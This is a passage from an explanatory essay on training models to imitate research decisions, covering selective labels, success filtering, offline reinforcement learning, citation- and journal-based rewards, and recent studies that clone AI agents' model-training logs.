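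Notes would help a clone only if it had learned to act on them. Suppose the notes in the new lab read "four inspections, no corrupted files". The clone of our researcher's best decisions might still inspect after the next jump, because nothing in its training data showed her choosing not to inspect. To learn this, a clone would need logs in which researchers wrote down what they had learned and then changed what they did.

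## Outcomes, luck and the experiments never run

To choose which researcher to clone, or to leave her mistakes out of the training data, we need to know which choices were good. A log records what happened after each choice, but not what would have happened if she had chosen differently. Suppose our researcher lowers the learning rate at step 20,000 and the loss settles after two days. Her choice looks like a success in the log, even if inspecting the data would have solved the problem in an hour.

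### Results for only one option

Data have selective labels when they contain outcomes only for the options somebody chose. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of bail. A judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. A defendant in jail can't miss a court date, so the records show what defendants would do on release only for those the judge released. Judges don't release people at random, so a model that predicts well for released defendants may be wrong about the jailed ones.

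Suppose a lab's logs contain 100 jumps in the loss. A researcher inspected the data after 40 of them and found a corrupted file 30 times. After the other 60 she lowered the learning rate without inspecting the data, so the logs don't show what caused those jumps. Inspection seems to find the cause 75% of the time, but corrupted files could have caused anywhere from 30 to 90 of the 100 jumps. If she inspects only when something looks suspicious, corrupted files probably caused much less than 75% of the other 60. More logs of the same kind would not narrow the range.

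Research logs have larger gaps than bail records because the judge in this example has two options, while our researcher had at least four and perhaps a fifth that nobody thought of.

Statisticians often correct a biased sample by giving more weight to underrepresented cases. This can't help if the sample contains no such cases. If every researcher lowers the learning rate after a small jump, no weighting will show what an inspection would have found. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes filling such gaps with extra training examples, on the assumption that experts who consistently agree are right. In research, this method would also treat a shared bad habit, such as keeping a poor default setting, as correct.

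Selective labels also make a clone hard to test. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) points out that the test data come from the same decision-makers the new system is supposed to improve on. The log contains the result if the clone recommends what the researcher did, but it usually has no result for a different recommendation, which is where the clone might be better than her.

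### Copying judges or predicting outcomes

Bail records allow a direct comparison between copying decisions and learning from outcomes. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used data on 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained one model on the released defendants to predict who would miss a court date. They trained another to predict whether the judge would release a defendant, which amounts to behavior cloning of the judges.

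To deal with the missing outcomes, they relied on the fact that judges get their cases more or less at random and that some are much more lenient than others. They started with the defendants whom the most lenient fifth of judges had released, so the records contained all their outcomes. They then used each model to select additional people to jail from among them until the jailing rate matched that of a stricter fifth of judges. Lakkaraju and colleagues call this method contraction. The table shows how much the number of missed court dates fell compared with the most lenient judges.

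| Group of judges | Increase in jailing rate (percentage points) | Reduction by the judges | Reduction by the model copying judges | Reduction by the model predicting outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second most lenient fifth | 6.6 | 9.9% | 13.4% | 20.1% |
| Third | 9.6 | 13.7% | 18.8% | 26.9% |
| Fourth | 13.5 | 20.6% | 25.4% | 34.9% |
| Strictest fifth | 22.3 | 30.7% | 39.9% | 49.8% |

The copying model did better than the judges in every row, although its training data contained no outcomes. Goldberg found the same effect with clinical psychologists. Models of individual judges showed it too, so it didn't come only from averaging many judges. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that what moved judges away from their usual pattern, such as their mood or a defendant's appearance, was mostly noise. That is encouraging for cloning, because it suggests that the reasons missing from a record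 are sometimes not useful.

Copying judges' decisions achieved only between a third and a half of the improvement that came from predicting outcomes. A model that copies judges also copies their consistent mistakes. For example, the judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the model that predicted outcomes placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of these released defendants missed a court date.

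Contraction can only evaluate jailing more people. To estimate the effect of also releasing some defendants whom judges had jailed, Kleinberg and colleagues had to assume that these defendants would behave like similar people whom judges had released. On that assumption, the model could reduce missed court dates by about 25% without jailing more people. Under their worst-case assumption, that everyone jailed by the most lenient judges would have missed a court date, the reduction was still about 14%.

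A lab could use contraction if it assigned training problems to researchers roughly at random, for example by rota. Suppose one researcher inspects the data after 80 of her 100 jumps and finds 24 corrupted files, while a colleague inspects after 40 of 100 and finds 14. A model could rank the first researcher's 80 inspections using only what she could see beforehand. If its top 40 include 20 of the corrupted files, it chooses inspections better than the colleague. This comparison doesn't require guessing the result of any inspection that never happened, but it doesn't cover the 20 jumps after which the first researcher didn't inspect the data.

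Most research decisions are less like bail decisions than this one is. Judges make the same decision about thousands of people, and a missed court date is easy to recognize. Labs usually give a problem to whoever is best placed to solve it, and it may take years to learn whether a project was worth doing.

### Cloning only the successes

A simpler way to use outcomes is to discard the projects that failed and clone the rest. By Bayes' rule, the best possible clone then learns

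P(a | h, success) ∝ P(a | h) × P(success | h, a)

A clone trained only on successful projects learns the researchers' policy, shifted towards moves that succeed more often. Suppose researchers choose a popular method 90% of the time, and it succeeds in 20% of projects. They choose an unpopular method 10% of the time, and it succeeds in 60%. Out of every 100 projects, 18 succeed with the popular method and 6 with the unpopular one. A clone trained on those 24 successes uses the popular method 75% of the time and succeeds 30% of the time, compared with 24% for the researchers. Filtering has helped, but always using the unpopular method would succeed twice as often as the clone.

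Filtering can do harm when success means an exceptional result. Suppose option A has a 10% chance of gaining 10 and otherwise gains nothing, while option B always gains 4. A gains 1 on average, so B is worth four times as much. A lab tries each option in 100 projects, and the results match these odds exactly. The table shows what a clone would learn from different selections of the 200 projects.

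| Projects used for training | How often the clone chooses A | Clone's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 50% | 2.5 |
| The 110 that gained anything | 9% | 3.7 |
| The 10 that gained 10 | 100% | 1 |

The strictest filter produces the worst clone. It keeps only the projects that gained 10, which all used A, so the clone is trained on no examples of B. Starting with a million projects would give the same result, because the filter would still remove the failures that show A is a bad bet.

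Whether A is a bad bet depends on what the gains are worth. If only a breakthrough matters and a gain of 4 is useless, A is the right choice and the strict filter is correct. So a lab that selects award-winning projects for training is deciding, perhaps without noticing, how much ordinary progress is worth.

Another approach keeps all the projects and gives the model each project's outcome as an extra input. The model is then given a high outcome and predicts the action that would go with it. This is called an outcome-conditioned policy, and Song and colleagues used one when they asked their model for a shortfall of zero. It works well if each action reliably leads to its result. When asked for a gain of 4, the policy chooses B and gains 4. When asked for 10, it always chooses A, because everyone who gained 10 had chosen A, but nine times out of ten it gains nothing. In a random environment,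 the policy selects actions as if they could bring about a lucky result. To avoid this, a model has to estimate the average result of each action, including the failures.

Selecting whole projects can also keep bad decisions and discard good ones. A successful project of 40 decisions might include a wasted week, which a clone would copy. A project that failed because a dataset turned out to be unusable might contain 39 good decisions, and the filter would remove them all.

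### When rewards beat imitation

In offline reinforcement learning, a model uses a fixed set of recorded actions and outcomes to learn which actions lead to high reward. For each situation and action, the model estimates the total reward that would follow if it took the action and then acted as well as it could. It picks the action with the highest estimate. Trained on the 200 projects above, it would value A at 1 and B at 4, so it would choose B.

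Luck is still a problem when there are few records. A lab that tried A only once would have a 10% chance of seeing it gain 10 and rating it above B. With two attempts, the chance would be 19%, because a single success would still give A an average of 5, which is enough to rate it above B. Conservative versions of offline reinforcement learning therefore subtract a penalty from the estimate for each action, and the penalty shrinks as records of that action accumulate.

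Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, compare the guarantees for the two methods. Their result depends on how well the records cover the best policy. Let C\* be the largest factor by which the best policy makes any choice in any situation more often than the records do. C\* is 1 if the records come from the best policy itself. If a project can earn a total reward of at most 1, then, ignoring constants and logarithms, the loss from cloning is at most

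(C\* − 1)T/2 + ST/N

and the loss from conservative offline reinforcement learning is at most

√(C\*ST/N) + C\*ST/N

T is roughly the number of decisions in a project, S is the number of possible situations, and N is the number of recorded decisions. As N grows, the second bound shrinks to zero, but the first never falls below (C\* − 1)T/2. With 40 decisions and a C\* of 1.01, that minimum is 0.2, a fifth of the possible reward. When C\* is 1, cloning has the better guarantee, and no method can improve on it much without further assumptions.

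Offline reinforcement learning can also outperform behavior cloning on nearly perfect demonstrations if only a few decisions in a project matter. At the other decisions, many actions are good enough, and offline reinforcement learning can learn this from the rewards, while cloning trains the model to match the expert's exact choice everywhere. Research may be like this, since many choices are easy to undo but a few, such as spending the last of the budget, are not.

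Mistakes in the data can be useful too. Kumar and colleagues trained simulated robots on multi-step tasks with either expert data or the same amount of noisier data that included failed attempts.

| Task | Cloning, expert data | Offline reinforcement learning, expert data | Offline reinforcement learning, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, grasp | 33.2% | 51.9% | 92.4% |
| Close, open, grasp | 17.4% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
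| Pick, place, open, grasp | 14.5% | 23.5% | 85.7% |

The failed attempts show what to avoid and how to recover from mistakes, which expert data rarely does. The method can also combine a good start from one failed attempt with a good finish from another, whereas filtering for success would discard both. But it needed careful tuning, without which offline reinforcement learning on expert data did worse than cloning on two of these three tasks.

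Offline reinforcement learning can have its advantage with noisy data even if the records leave out some possible actions. Kumar and colleagues require only that the records include, reasonably often, the choices that the best policy would make more than rarely. Research logs may not meet even this condition. Marin's team stopped its first set of loss spikes by changing the attention layers. If an archive contained no attempt at this change, offline reinforcement learning would have no evidence that it works, and the penalty on rare actions would steer the model away from it.

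Rewards don't compensate for hidden reasons either. If a colleague's unrecorded warnings always led the researcher to the right choice, then removing the file and keeping it would both have worked every time in the logs. Offline reinforcement learning couldn't learn from those rewards when to do which, so it would be right half the time, like the clone.

A model can learn about moves that nobody in the archive made by trying them. In early experience, a 2025 approach for language-model agents, an agent takes actions that the expert didn't choose and trains on the situations that result, so it doesn't need a reward. It can learn to predict where each action leads, or to explain why the expert's action was better.

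At step 20,000, such an agent would try all four moves. It would see the loss jump again after it changed the seed or lowered the learning rate, and learn something about corrupted data that it couldn't learn from the original log. But rerunning the training can take days, whereas trying another link on a website takes seconds. Early experience therefore seems most practical for small experiments, or for decisions where a quick test predicts the result of a long run.

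### Citations as a reward

Offline reinforcement learning needs a reward for every project, and most research logs don't contain one. Citations are an obvious substitute because they already exist for millions of papers. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used 2.1 million papers to build 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and a similar time, one with far more citations than the other. They then used reinforcement learning to reward a model for correctly guessing which paper had more citations, after it had read both titles and abstracts and reasoned about them.

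An answer counted as correct only if the model picked the same paper after the order was swapped, so random guessing scores 25%. Training raised a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above the 81.6% of OpenAI's much more general GPT-5.4. On papers from 2025, after the training period, the Qwen model improved from 71.7% to 83.1%. It also got better at predicting which of two conference submissions had received higher review scores, and the gains persisted when both papers were linked to the same computer scientist.

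The smallest model scored 5.3% before training, far below random guessing, so its answers must have depended heavily on the order of the papers. Part of its rise to 61.9% probably came from learning to ignore the order, which has little to do with taste.

Tong and colleagues then used a trained judge as the reward in training a second model to propose follow-up ideas to recent papers. Three other language models preferred this model's ideas to those it had proposed before training in 81.5% of comparisons. But the figure was 73.0% when an untrained model served as the judge during training, so most of the gain over an even split didn't depend on citations. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested the ideas by experiment.

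Citation counts also reflect the field's biases. A paper on a fashionable topic can collect many citations for modest work, and an important paper may go unrecognized for years. Matching papers by field and date doesn't remove either effect. Timing is another problem, because an abstract usually reports results the researchers didn't have when they chose their experiments. And a citation count applies to a whole paper, so a clone can't learn from it which of the many decisions behind the paper were good.

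### Journals as demonstrators

In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) instead trained models on where papers were published. They reduced each published article to a short pitch of its question and theoretical framing, without the methods, results or names. Experts had sorted the journals in each field into four tiers, and the model had to predict the tier from the pitch. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

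They used supervised fine-tuning to train models to output a single word, the name of the tier. The loss was the same as in behavior cloning, with a field's editors and reviewers together serving as the demonstrator. A few thousand examples per field were enough for the best model in each of eight social sciences to score between 55.0% (public administration) and 85.5% (psychology).

Forty-eight journal editors and editorial board members also judged the management research pitches. Their majority vote was right 41.6% of the time, excluding ties, while the best fine-tuned model reached 59.2%. Eleven leading general models averaged 31.1%. This is good evidence that cloning can learn something from past decisions that individual experts struggle to apply and general models don't apply when asked.

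This result is weaker evidence that the model can identify good ideas. The correct answer was the journal's tier, so a model that had learned journals' prejudices would score well. Gong, Li and Zhou warn that their models may favor incremental work and dominant schools of thought, as the institutions do. Selective labels also affect these data, because every pitch came from a published article. The data therefore exclude ideas that researchers abandoned or that every journal rejected.

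Standards also change. A model trained on articles from 2015 to 2020 correctly rated 46.7% of recent pitches, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on newer articles. The model trained on older articles rated too many pitches as exceptional. Gong, Li and Zhou attribute this to tougher competition for the top journals. A clone of old research logs could become outdated similarly, for instance by recommending small models because its demonstrators couldn't afford large ones.

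Reinforcement learning did worse here than plain imitation. A model that learned to reason before choosing a tier reached only 40.3% in management. One would expect the opposite from Kumar and colleagues' robots, but the tasks differ. Rewards can teach a robot about consequences because its actions affect what happens next, whereas naming a journal tier has no consequences to learn about.

### Hindsight during training

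The best evidence about a research proposal arrives after someone has to decide whether to pursue it. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this later evidence to train a model but withheld it when the model was in use. They worked mainly on quantum research and reconstructed what each proposal would have looked like before the work began.

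Their method gives language models two roles, student and teacher, and leaves the models' weights unchanged. The student sees only a proposal and the literature available at the time. It scores the proposal on six criteria, such as novelty and depth, or picks the better of two proposals. When the student makes a mistake, the teacher looks at what happened later, including the results, follow-up work and citations, and edits the student's written instructions. For example, it might add a rule that claims of novelty need support from the literature. A check rejects edits that give away the outcome, and the rest are kept only if they improve the student's answers on other proposals.

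To find out whether hindsight mattered, Fan and colleagues also ran the procedure with a teacher that saw no later evidence. One small student model judged 56.7% of proposal pairs correctly in both orders without this training, 53.3% after training with the restricted teacher and 66.7% after training with the full one. All the reported scores on this test are multiples of one-thirtieth, which suggests that it had only 30 pairs. If so, the student judged four more pairs correctly with the full teacher than with the restricted one.

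The answers counted as correct in this test came from a panel of language models that had also seen the later evidence. The result therefore shows that the student moved closer to the panel's answers, but not that those answers were right. Fan and colleagues accept this limitation and use the test to check whether their method transfers hindsight.

They also adapted the system to seven real researchers in quantum algorithms, using 15 comparisons from each. It then predicted each researcher's preferences on ten further comparisons and scored 0.693, weighted by the researchers' confidence. Without hindsight distillation, it scored 0.670. On 70 comparisons, a difference that small could easily be chance.

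Hindsight can still reward luck. If a teacher is shown that a project using option A gained 10, it may write a rule favoring bold proposals like that one. Testing each rule on other proposals protects against this if they include cases where A failed. But Fan and colleagues reconstructed their proposals from papers, and many of the failures probably never became papers. Anthropic's hindsight judge had a similar weakness.

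### What a better log would hold

Many of these gaps come from what researchers leave out of their logs, so a lab could close some by keeping better records. Air Street Press' *AI needs science's search history*, an essay from an investment firm, proposes recording the evidence available at each decision, the options considered, the expected result and cost of each, the choice and the reason for it, what happened, and how the researcher's view changed. It justifies the last two partly by arguing that a failed experiment teaches little unless researchers record what failed.

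The main part of such a record for the jump at step 20,000 might look like this. The researcher fills in the first three columns before running anything.

| Option | Forecast chance of fixing the jump | Cost | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect the data | 55% | 1 hour | Chosen: a colleague warned her about a file | Found a corrupted file |
| Lower the learning rate | 25% | 2 days | Rejected, then run anyway | Loss jumped again |
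| Rerun with another seed | 10% | 3 days | Rejected | Unknown |
| Remove her change | 10% | 3 days | Rejected | Unknown |

The stated reason records the colleague's warning, and the list of options shows that she considered and rejected the learning rate. The time and money each option requires matter because an option that needs little of either can be right even if it will probably fail. Recording them also helps show when a choice reflects a lab's resources rather than its judgment. Air Street Press points out that a lab without an expensive microscope will seem to have judged it rarely useful.

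Forecasts help to separate judgment from luck. Suppose a researcher recorded that option A had a 10% chance of gaining 10 and option B a certain gain of 4. Choosing A was then a poor bet for anyone who wants the highest average gain, even if it succeeded. Outcomes can also show whether the forecasts are reliable. Over many decisions, about half of the moves she rated at 50% should work. If only a fifth of them do, a clone should not learn to rely on her estimates.

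None of this shows what the rejected options would have done, which can only be learned by running some of them. Air Street Press suggests sometimes running the second-best option when the decision is important enough to justify the extra work. It would be better to choose those decisions at random, because researchers would otherwise pick the rejected options they secretly believed in.

Even a few random trials can help. In the example with 100 jumps, the researcher inspected the data 40 times and found 30 corrupted files. Suppose the lab randomly picks 12 of the other 60 jumps, inspects the data and finds 3 corrupted files. That suggests about 15 corrupted files among the 60, and 45 among all 100. Without the trials, the total could have been anything from 30 to 90. The trials also test her judgment. With the costs used earlier, inspecting was worthwhile if the chance of a corrupted file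 was at least 20%. The estimated chance for the jumps she ignored is 25%, so she may be inspecting too rarely, although 12 inspections are too few to be sure.

Those trials would take 12 hours. Options that need three days of training would take much longer to test this way, so a lab might test them on smaller models or stop the runs early.

Scientists can already record their intentions before they have results by submitting a Registered Report. They send their rationale, methods and analysis plan for peer review before they have data, and the journal agrees in principle to publish whatever they find. Unlike a Registered Report, which fixes a single plan in advance, a decision record would need to track the plan as it changed.

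The records also have to be honest. If researchers know that someone will score their decisions, they may list weak alternatives to make their choice look good, or fill in the forecasts afterwards. A lab could prevent late entries by having its software lock the forecasts when the experiment starts. Weak alternatives are harder to prevent, but if the lab sometimes runs a rejected option at random, a researcher who lists only bad ones risks having to spend three days on one of them.

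## What models learned from recorded research decisions

So far, researchers have trained models on less detailed records of research decisions than the one described above. Gong and colleagues recovered human decisions from the code histories of published projects. Other teams recorded AI agents at work, which produces much fuller logs, but models trained on them learn to imitate AI agents rather than human researchers.

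### Decisions recovered from code histories

Gong and colleagues began with about 15,000 papers from NeurIPS 2022 to 2025. They kept a project only if its code was public and its history included at least five commits, spread over at least 30 days, before the paper appeared. After further checks, 677 projects remained.

GPT-5.6 Sol then read each project's commits in order and grouped them into decisions. For example, a new routing component, an updated training script and a set of plots might be grouped as the decision to study a new router. The model had to quote supporting code for every decision, and the software discarded any quotation that didn't match the stored code exactly. The final dataset has 13,271 decisions from 599 projects, with a median of 15 per project. About half concern experiments. By the end of the recorded history, the researchers had replaced 12.1% of their decisions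 with later ones and abandoned another 11.5%.

However, the data don't include results. The software removed the outputs from notebooks (files that mix code with what it produced) and kept only basic details of log files. The instructions to GPT-5.6 Sol also prohibited inventing motives or observations. This makes the decisions more trustworthy, but a model trained on them learns from researchers' earlier actions and not from what those actions produced. In our researcher's project, the history might show that she added a new layer and chose a dataset, and the next decision might be to remove a file. The jump in the loss would be a hidden reason, like every other experimental result that influenced a decision in this dataset.

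### Scoring resemblance

The task is to predict a project's next decision. A language model compares the prediction with the real decision and gives up to 2 points for matching the part of the project acted on and up to 2 for matching the kind of action, such as adding, replacing or removing something. Exact settings don't count, so predicting a batch size of 128 when the researchers chose 32 earns all 4 points. Predicting a decrease in a setting they increased earns 2.

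The scoring works as intended on simple checks. Paraphrases of the real decision scored 4.00 on average, related but deliberately different decisions scored 2.39, and unrelated ones scored 0.10. But the score only measures how closely a prediction matches the real decision, not whether that decision worked. If researchers replaced their loss function and abandoned the replacement a week later, a model that predicted the replacement would still get full marks.

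### Rules distilled from the logs

Before training any models, Gong and colleagues tested whether the decisions were useful as advice. Opus 5 read the decisions from 19 projects and wrote instructions, called a "skill", for choosing what to do next. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, then predicted the next decision in 134 other projects after seeing only the first one, two or three decisions in each. The table shows the average results across these three cases.

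| Extra help for the model | Average score out of 4 |
|---|---|
| None | 1.33 |
| Skill written from the final papers | 1.33 |
| Skill written from decisions in shuffled order | 1.35 |
| Decisions from the two most relevant projects | 1.44 |
| Skill written from decisions in their real order | 1.62 |

The decision histories therefore contain something useful for this task that the final papers lack. It seems to be the order of the decisions, because shuffling the decisions within each project removed almost all of the benefit. Knowing what usually comes next in a project is a large part of workflow.

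The text of the skill supports the same conclusion. According to the rule Opus 5 considered most reliable, a project with data but no measure of success will define one next, and a project with a method and a measure but no ablation will vary its newest setting. If no rule clearly applies, the model should predict the same category of decision about the same object as last time, which Opus 5 called "the modal behavior at all three prefix lengths". This default is close to the copycat's rule. Opus 5 also listed things that nobody could infer so early in a project, including whether the researchers would keep the decision or reverse it.

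Some of the advice does resemble judgment. One pattern GPT-6 Astra found across projects was to build a small, tractable problem when several causes could explain a result. In two examples, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a remedy when it didn't have the skills, but when it had them it proposed finding out which component needed repair. That would be good advice at step 20,000. But these are only two examples, and nobody ran the suggested experiments.

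### When better prediction stops helping

Gong and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to imitate the researchers' decisions directly, using 375 examples from the early stages of 125 projects. On test projects, the model's perplexity fell throughout the five passes through the data, meaning it gave the real decisions higher probabilities. The similarity score of its top prediction rose from 1.03 to 1.20 by the third pass and then stopped improving.

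One likely reason is that the behavior cloning loss covers every word and number in a decision, while the score ignores wording and exact settings. After the third pass, the model may have been learning mainly how researchers phrase their decisions. Whatever the reason, a lab that chose between clones by loss on held-out logs would have kept training for no benefit.

Reinforcement learning helped more. The model wrote eight predictions for each history, and GPT-5.6 Sol's similarity scores served as the reward. The average score rose to 1.51. Opus 5, which didn't provide the rewards, also scored the model higher, at 1.64 compared with 1.33 after cloning, so the improvement was not limited to GPT-5.6 Sol's scores. The model got better at imitating the researchers, but its training didn't include information about which decisions had worked.

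Even 1.51 is well below the 2.39 for decisions written to be related but different. This is a weak test of what models could learn from human logs, since the history includes no results and there are so few examples. It also can't reveal compounding errors, because the model predicts one decision at a time and always continues from the researchers' own history.

### Logs from AI agents

An AI agent's log normally contains everything the agent saw, so cloning from it largely avoids the problem of hidden reasons. Two teams tried this in November 2026 and tested their clones on *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026). In this benchmark, an agent has ten hours on one powerful GPU to train a base language model, which has only learned to predict text, to do well on a particular test. The trained model's result determines the agent's score. The agent works from its own history throughout,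 so compounding errors will lower the score.

*RSI-Prime* (Zheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) collected 350 complete logs of agents training models, each for a different benchmark, and fine-tuned GLM-5.3, an open-source model, on them. Its overall score rose from 36.56, an average over three runs, to 45.61. The variation between runs before fine-tuning implies a standard deviation of roughly 1.7 points for a single run's overall score, so a gain of 9 points is very unlikely to be luck.

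More than half of the gain came from HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, where the score doubled from 23.58 to 47.77. The training logs contained material related to HumanEval, a programming test that makes up about 11% of the overall score. This overlap can't explain the improvement, because the plain clone did slightly worse on HumanEval than the untrained agent.

Zheng and colleagues don't name the agent that produced the logs, so readers can't tell whether the clone outperformed it. The best agent in their comparison, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, scored 53.68. If the logs came from an agent that good, training closed about half the gap between the untrained GLM-5.3 and that agent. If they came from an agent like the untrained GLM-5.3, the clone did much better than the agent it copied.

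### Choosing what not to copy

Zheng and colleagues tried three ways of masking the logs so that the clone wouldn't learn the bad decisions in them. Masked parts of a log stay in the history but are removed from the loss. The first method masked messages whose commands had failed. The second left only the steps that seemed most important for completing the task unmasked. For the third, AI annotators identified 90,738 records of decisions and judged the analysis, the choice and the execution in each. The clone learned only from messages in which every decision had passed.

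| What the clone learned from | Share of the text | Decisions later judged sound | PostTrainBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 87.3% | 45.61 |
| Messages without failed commands | 89.2% | 91.7% | 45.12 |
| The most important steps | 76.6% | 90.2% | 43.21 |
| Decisions judged sound | 75.5% | 96.1% | 48.24 |

Masking commands that failed didn't help, perhaps because a command can run without errors and still train a model on the wrong data. Selecting important steps also failed, perhaps because an agent can carry out an important step badly. If judging each decision in context is what raised the score to 48.24, imitation works better when something able to judge the decisions has already chosen which ones to imitate.

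The evidence for this is suggestive. The untrained agent's score is an average of several runs, but each trained model's score comes from a single run. If the trained models' scores vary as much as the untrained agent's did, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 2.4 points, so the 2.63-point advantage over plain cloning could be chance. But the model cloned from sound decisions beat the plain clone on all six tests. HumanEval, the test with the overlap, accounts for about 0.6 of the 2.63 points.

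The clone's decisions were also judged sound more often than the plain clone's. The share rose from 79% to 95% for choosing what the model should learn to optimize and from 84% to 96% for choosing data sources, both of which call for judgment. However, the judge was GLM-5.3, the model that Zheng and colleagues were training. The clone had also learned only from decisions that had passed a review, so we would expect it to pass a similar review more often. Among the other three clones, the one with the lowest share of decisions judged sound had the highest benchmark score, so the judge's approval doesn't reliably indicate better results.

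Human reviewers checked the annotations in a random sample of 400 records and accepted 97.5% of the quality judgments, but they saw each judgment and its justification before deciding.

Many of the faults Zheng and colleagues describe are failures to carry out a reasonable plan. One agent chose to mix two kinds of data 55 to 45, then built a different mixture. Others waited for an evaluation without checking that it had started. Learning to avoid these mistakes improves workflow. But the annotators also found fault with 12.8% of decisions about where to get data, compared with 7.6% of all decisions, so the masking removed some poor choices as well as careless work.

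### A clone that passed its demonstrators

*Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used advanced models as demonstrators. It turned published research into 281 model-training tasks, recorded the models attempting them, and kept 324 sessions that passed checks on both the agent's behavior and its results. After training to imitate these sessions, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model raised its PostTrainBench score from 13.08 to 29.95.

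Gao and colleagues describe the models they copied as weaker than GLM-5.2, which scored 29.52, so the clone seems to have surpassed the models it learned from. This is possible because the filters removed many of those models' bad sessions.

Cloning worked better when sessions were selected for both good behavior and good results than for either alone. On a shorter version of the benchmark, a model trained on sessions that passed both filters scored 53.29, compared with 30.66 for the behavior filter alone and 26.13 for the results filter alone. Selecting only for results can keep sessions that succeeded by luck despite bad habits, and selecting only for behavior can keep well-conducted sessions that achieved nothing. More than half of the advantage over the behavior filter came from a single test of how well models call software tools, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

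Much of the overall gain came from completing training runs more often. The benchmark has 28 combinations of base model and test. Before cloning, the Qwen model completed at least one training run in 15 of them and ended with an improved model in 11. After cloning, it completed at least one in all 28 and ended with an improved model in 26.

By a rough calculation, finishing more often would account for a little under half of the total gain. The calculation assumes that each combination without an improvement stayed at the base models' average score of 7.53. The remaining combinations would then have improved by an average of about 14 points before cloning and 24 points after. If the clone had improved 26 combinations by only 14 points each, it would have scored about 20.6.

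The rest came from larger improvements, which Gao and colleagues link to several practices the clone had learned. It trained all of a model's weights and correctly set the marker that ends an answer, which stopped the trained model from rambling. Both are good routines. The clone also chose suitable datasets, then examined its failures and adjusted the training data, which is closer to judgment.

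The proportion of training attempts that improved on earlier ones is a more direct measure of how well an agent chooses. For the 35-billion-parameter model, this proportion rose from 25% to 35% after cloning, but the model made only 68 attempts before cloning, so the rise could be chance. A 9-billion-parameter model made 13 attempts before cloning and 247 after, while the proportion that improved on earlier ones went from 15% to 12%. The smaller model had learned to keep experimenting, but there was no sign that it was choosing better experiments.

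The filters also left gaps in the training data. The demonstrators rarely made progress on difficult mathematics, so few of those sessions passed, and the clone remained weak on competition mathematics. On a test of open-ended writing and conversation, large gains often came from training on answers from a stronger model. None of the recorded sessions used this strategy, so the clone never learned it.

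### Unfamiliar tasks and familiar habits

Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026), in *ML-AutoResearch*, provide better evidence that cloned skills carry over to other tasks. They trained student models to imitate 17,000 sessions in which GPT-5 worked on automatically generated machine-learning problems. The largest student's score rose from 0.126 to 0.420 on MLAgentBench, a set of tasks with different code and goals. None of the 555 training problems closely resembled the test tasks.

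Before cloning, the student models often repeated the same ineffective edits until they ran out of turns. Afterwards they mostly escaped these loops, which is encouraging because the copycat problem could have made the loops worse. They then failed most often by submitting answers in the wrong format. The clones also quickly suggested better settings for training a small language model. Cai and colleagues nonetheless say that imitation taught the models to carry out experiments and refine them in response to feedback. They propose reinforcement learning as the next step because their method doesn't directly optimize exploration or novelty.

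Choosing what to study is the focus of Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryRSI*. Their agents developed hypotheses from medical and biological data, and AI reviewers compared the hypotheses. Each session received a weight *w* according to how much it had contributed to good ones. The model then trained on a weighted version of the behavior cloning loss,

L(π) = − Σ (w/m) Σ log π(a | h)

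The outer sum covers the sessions, and the inner sum covers the *m* tokens that contributed to each session's hypotheses. Sessions with more of these tokens therefore have more influence on the clone, and sessions without any have none. Each round could also change the software that coordinated the agents, so the training may not explain the whole effect.

After two rounds, GPT-5.6 Sol rated the hypotheses higher overall, at 5.39 compared with 4.86. The separate ratings moved in different directions.

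| Quality of the hypotheses | Before | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Could a test prove it wrong? | 4.00 | 6.20 |
| Considers other explanations | 4.44 | 5.98 |
| Feasible to test | 4.79 | 5.87 |
| Importance | 6.48 | 6.04 |
| Novelty | 4.87 | 4.58 |

The model became better at planning a test and slightly worse, in the judge's view, at choosing something important to test. Ratings of its decisions about when to stop barely changed. The share of episodes in which it opened a new question fell from 21.7% to 5.0%. Developing an existing hypothesis may often be the right choice, but a drop like this would also be expected if cloned models underproduce rare actions.

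Zhong and colleagues also looked for later papers that supplied a concrete way to develop or test each hypothesis. They found one for 6.3% of their model's hypotheses, compared with 2.5% for OpenAI's models and 2.3% for Anthropic's. This measure is closer to a real outcome than a judge's rating is, but they left the untrained model out of the comparison, so it doesn't show what training added. The search also used only the opening of each proposal, which put long ones like Claude's at a disadvantage. Among proposals that passed the search stage, the rates were 20.8% for their model and 20.0% for Claude. A matching paper also shows only that other scientists took an interest in a related idea, and the hypothesis could still be false.

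### Workflow or judgment?

The rules distilled from human projects, the increase in completed runs and the smaller Qwen clone's many unproductive experiments all fit the view that these models learned only workflow. The results for GLM-5.3 fit it less well. GLM-5.3 was already a capable agent before cloning, yet its score rose by 9 points on a benchmark that measures the models it produces. Better formatting or patience may not be enough to explain that gain.

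A third possibility is that an agent might learn recipes, such as that a certain dataset works well for health questions or that training all the weights usually beats training a few. This knowledge is more than routine and improves the agent's choices, but it isn't judgment if the agent can't tell when a recipe no longer applies. The large gain on HealthBench could come from one good recipe. Both PostTrainBench teams trained and tested their clones on the same general kind of project, so either good recipes or good judgment could explain their scores.

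A tester could separate them by changing the conditions so that the usual recipe is wrong, for example by giving the agent one hour instead of ten, or a dataset with a familiar name and corrupted contents.

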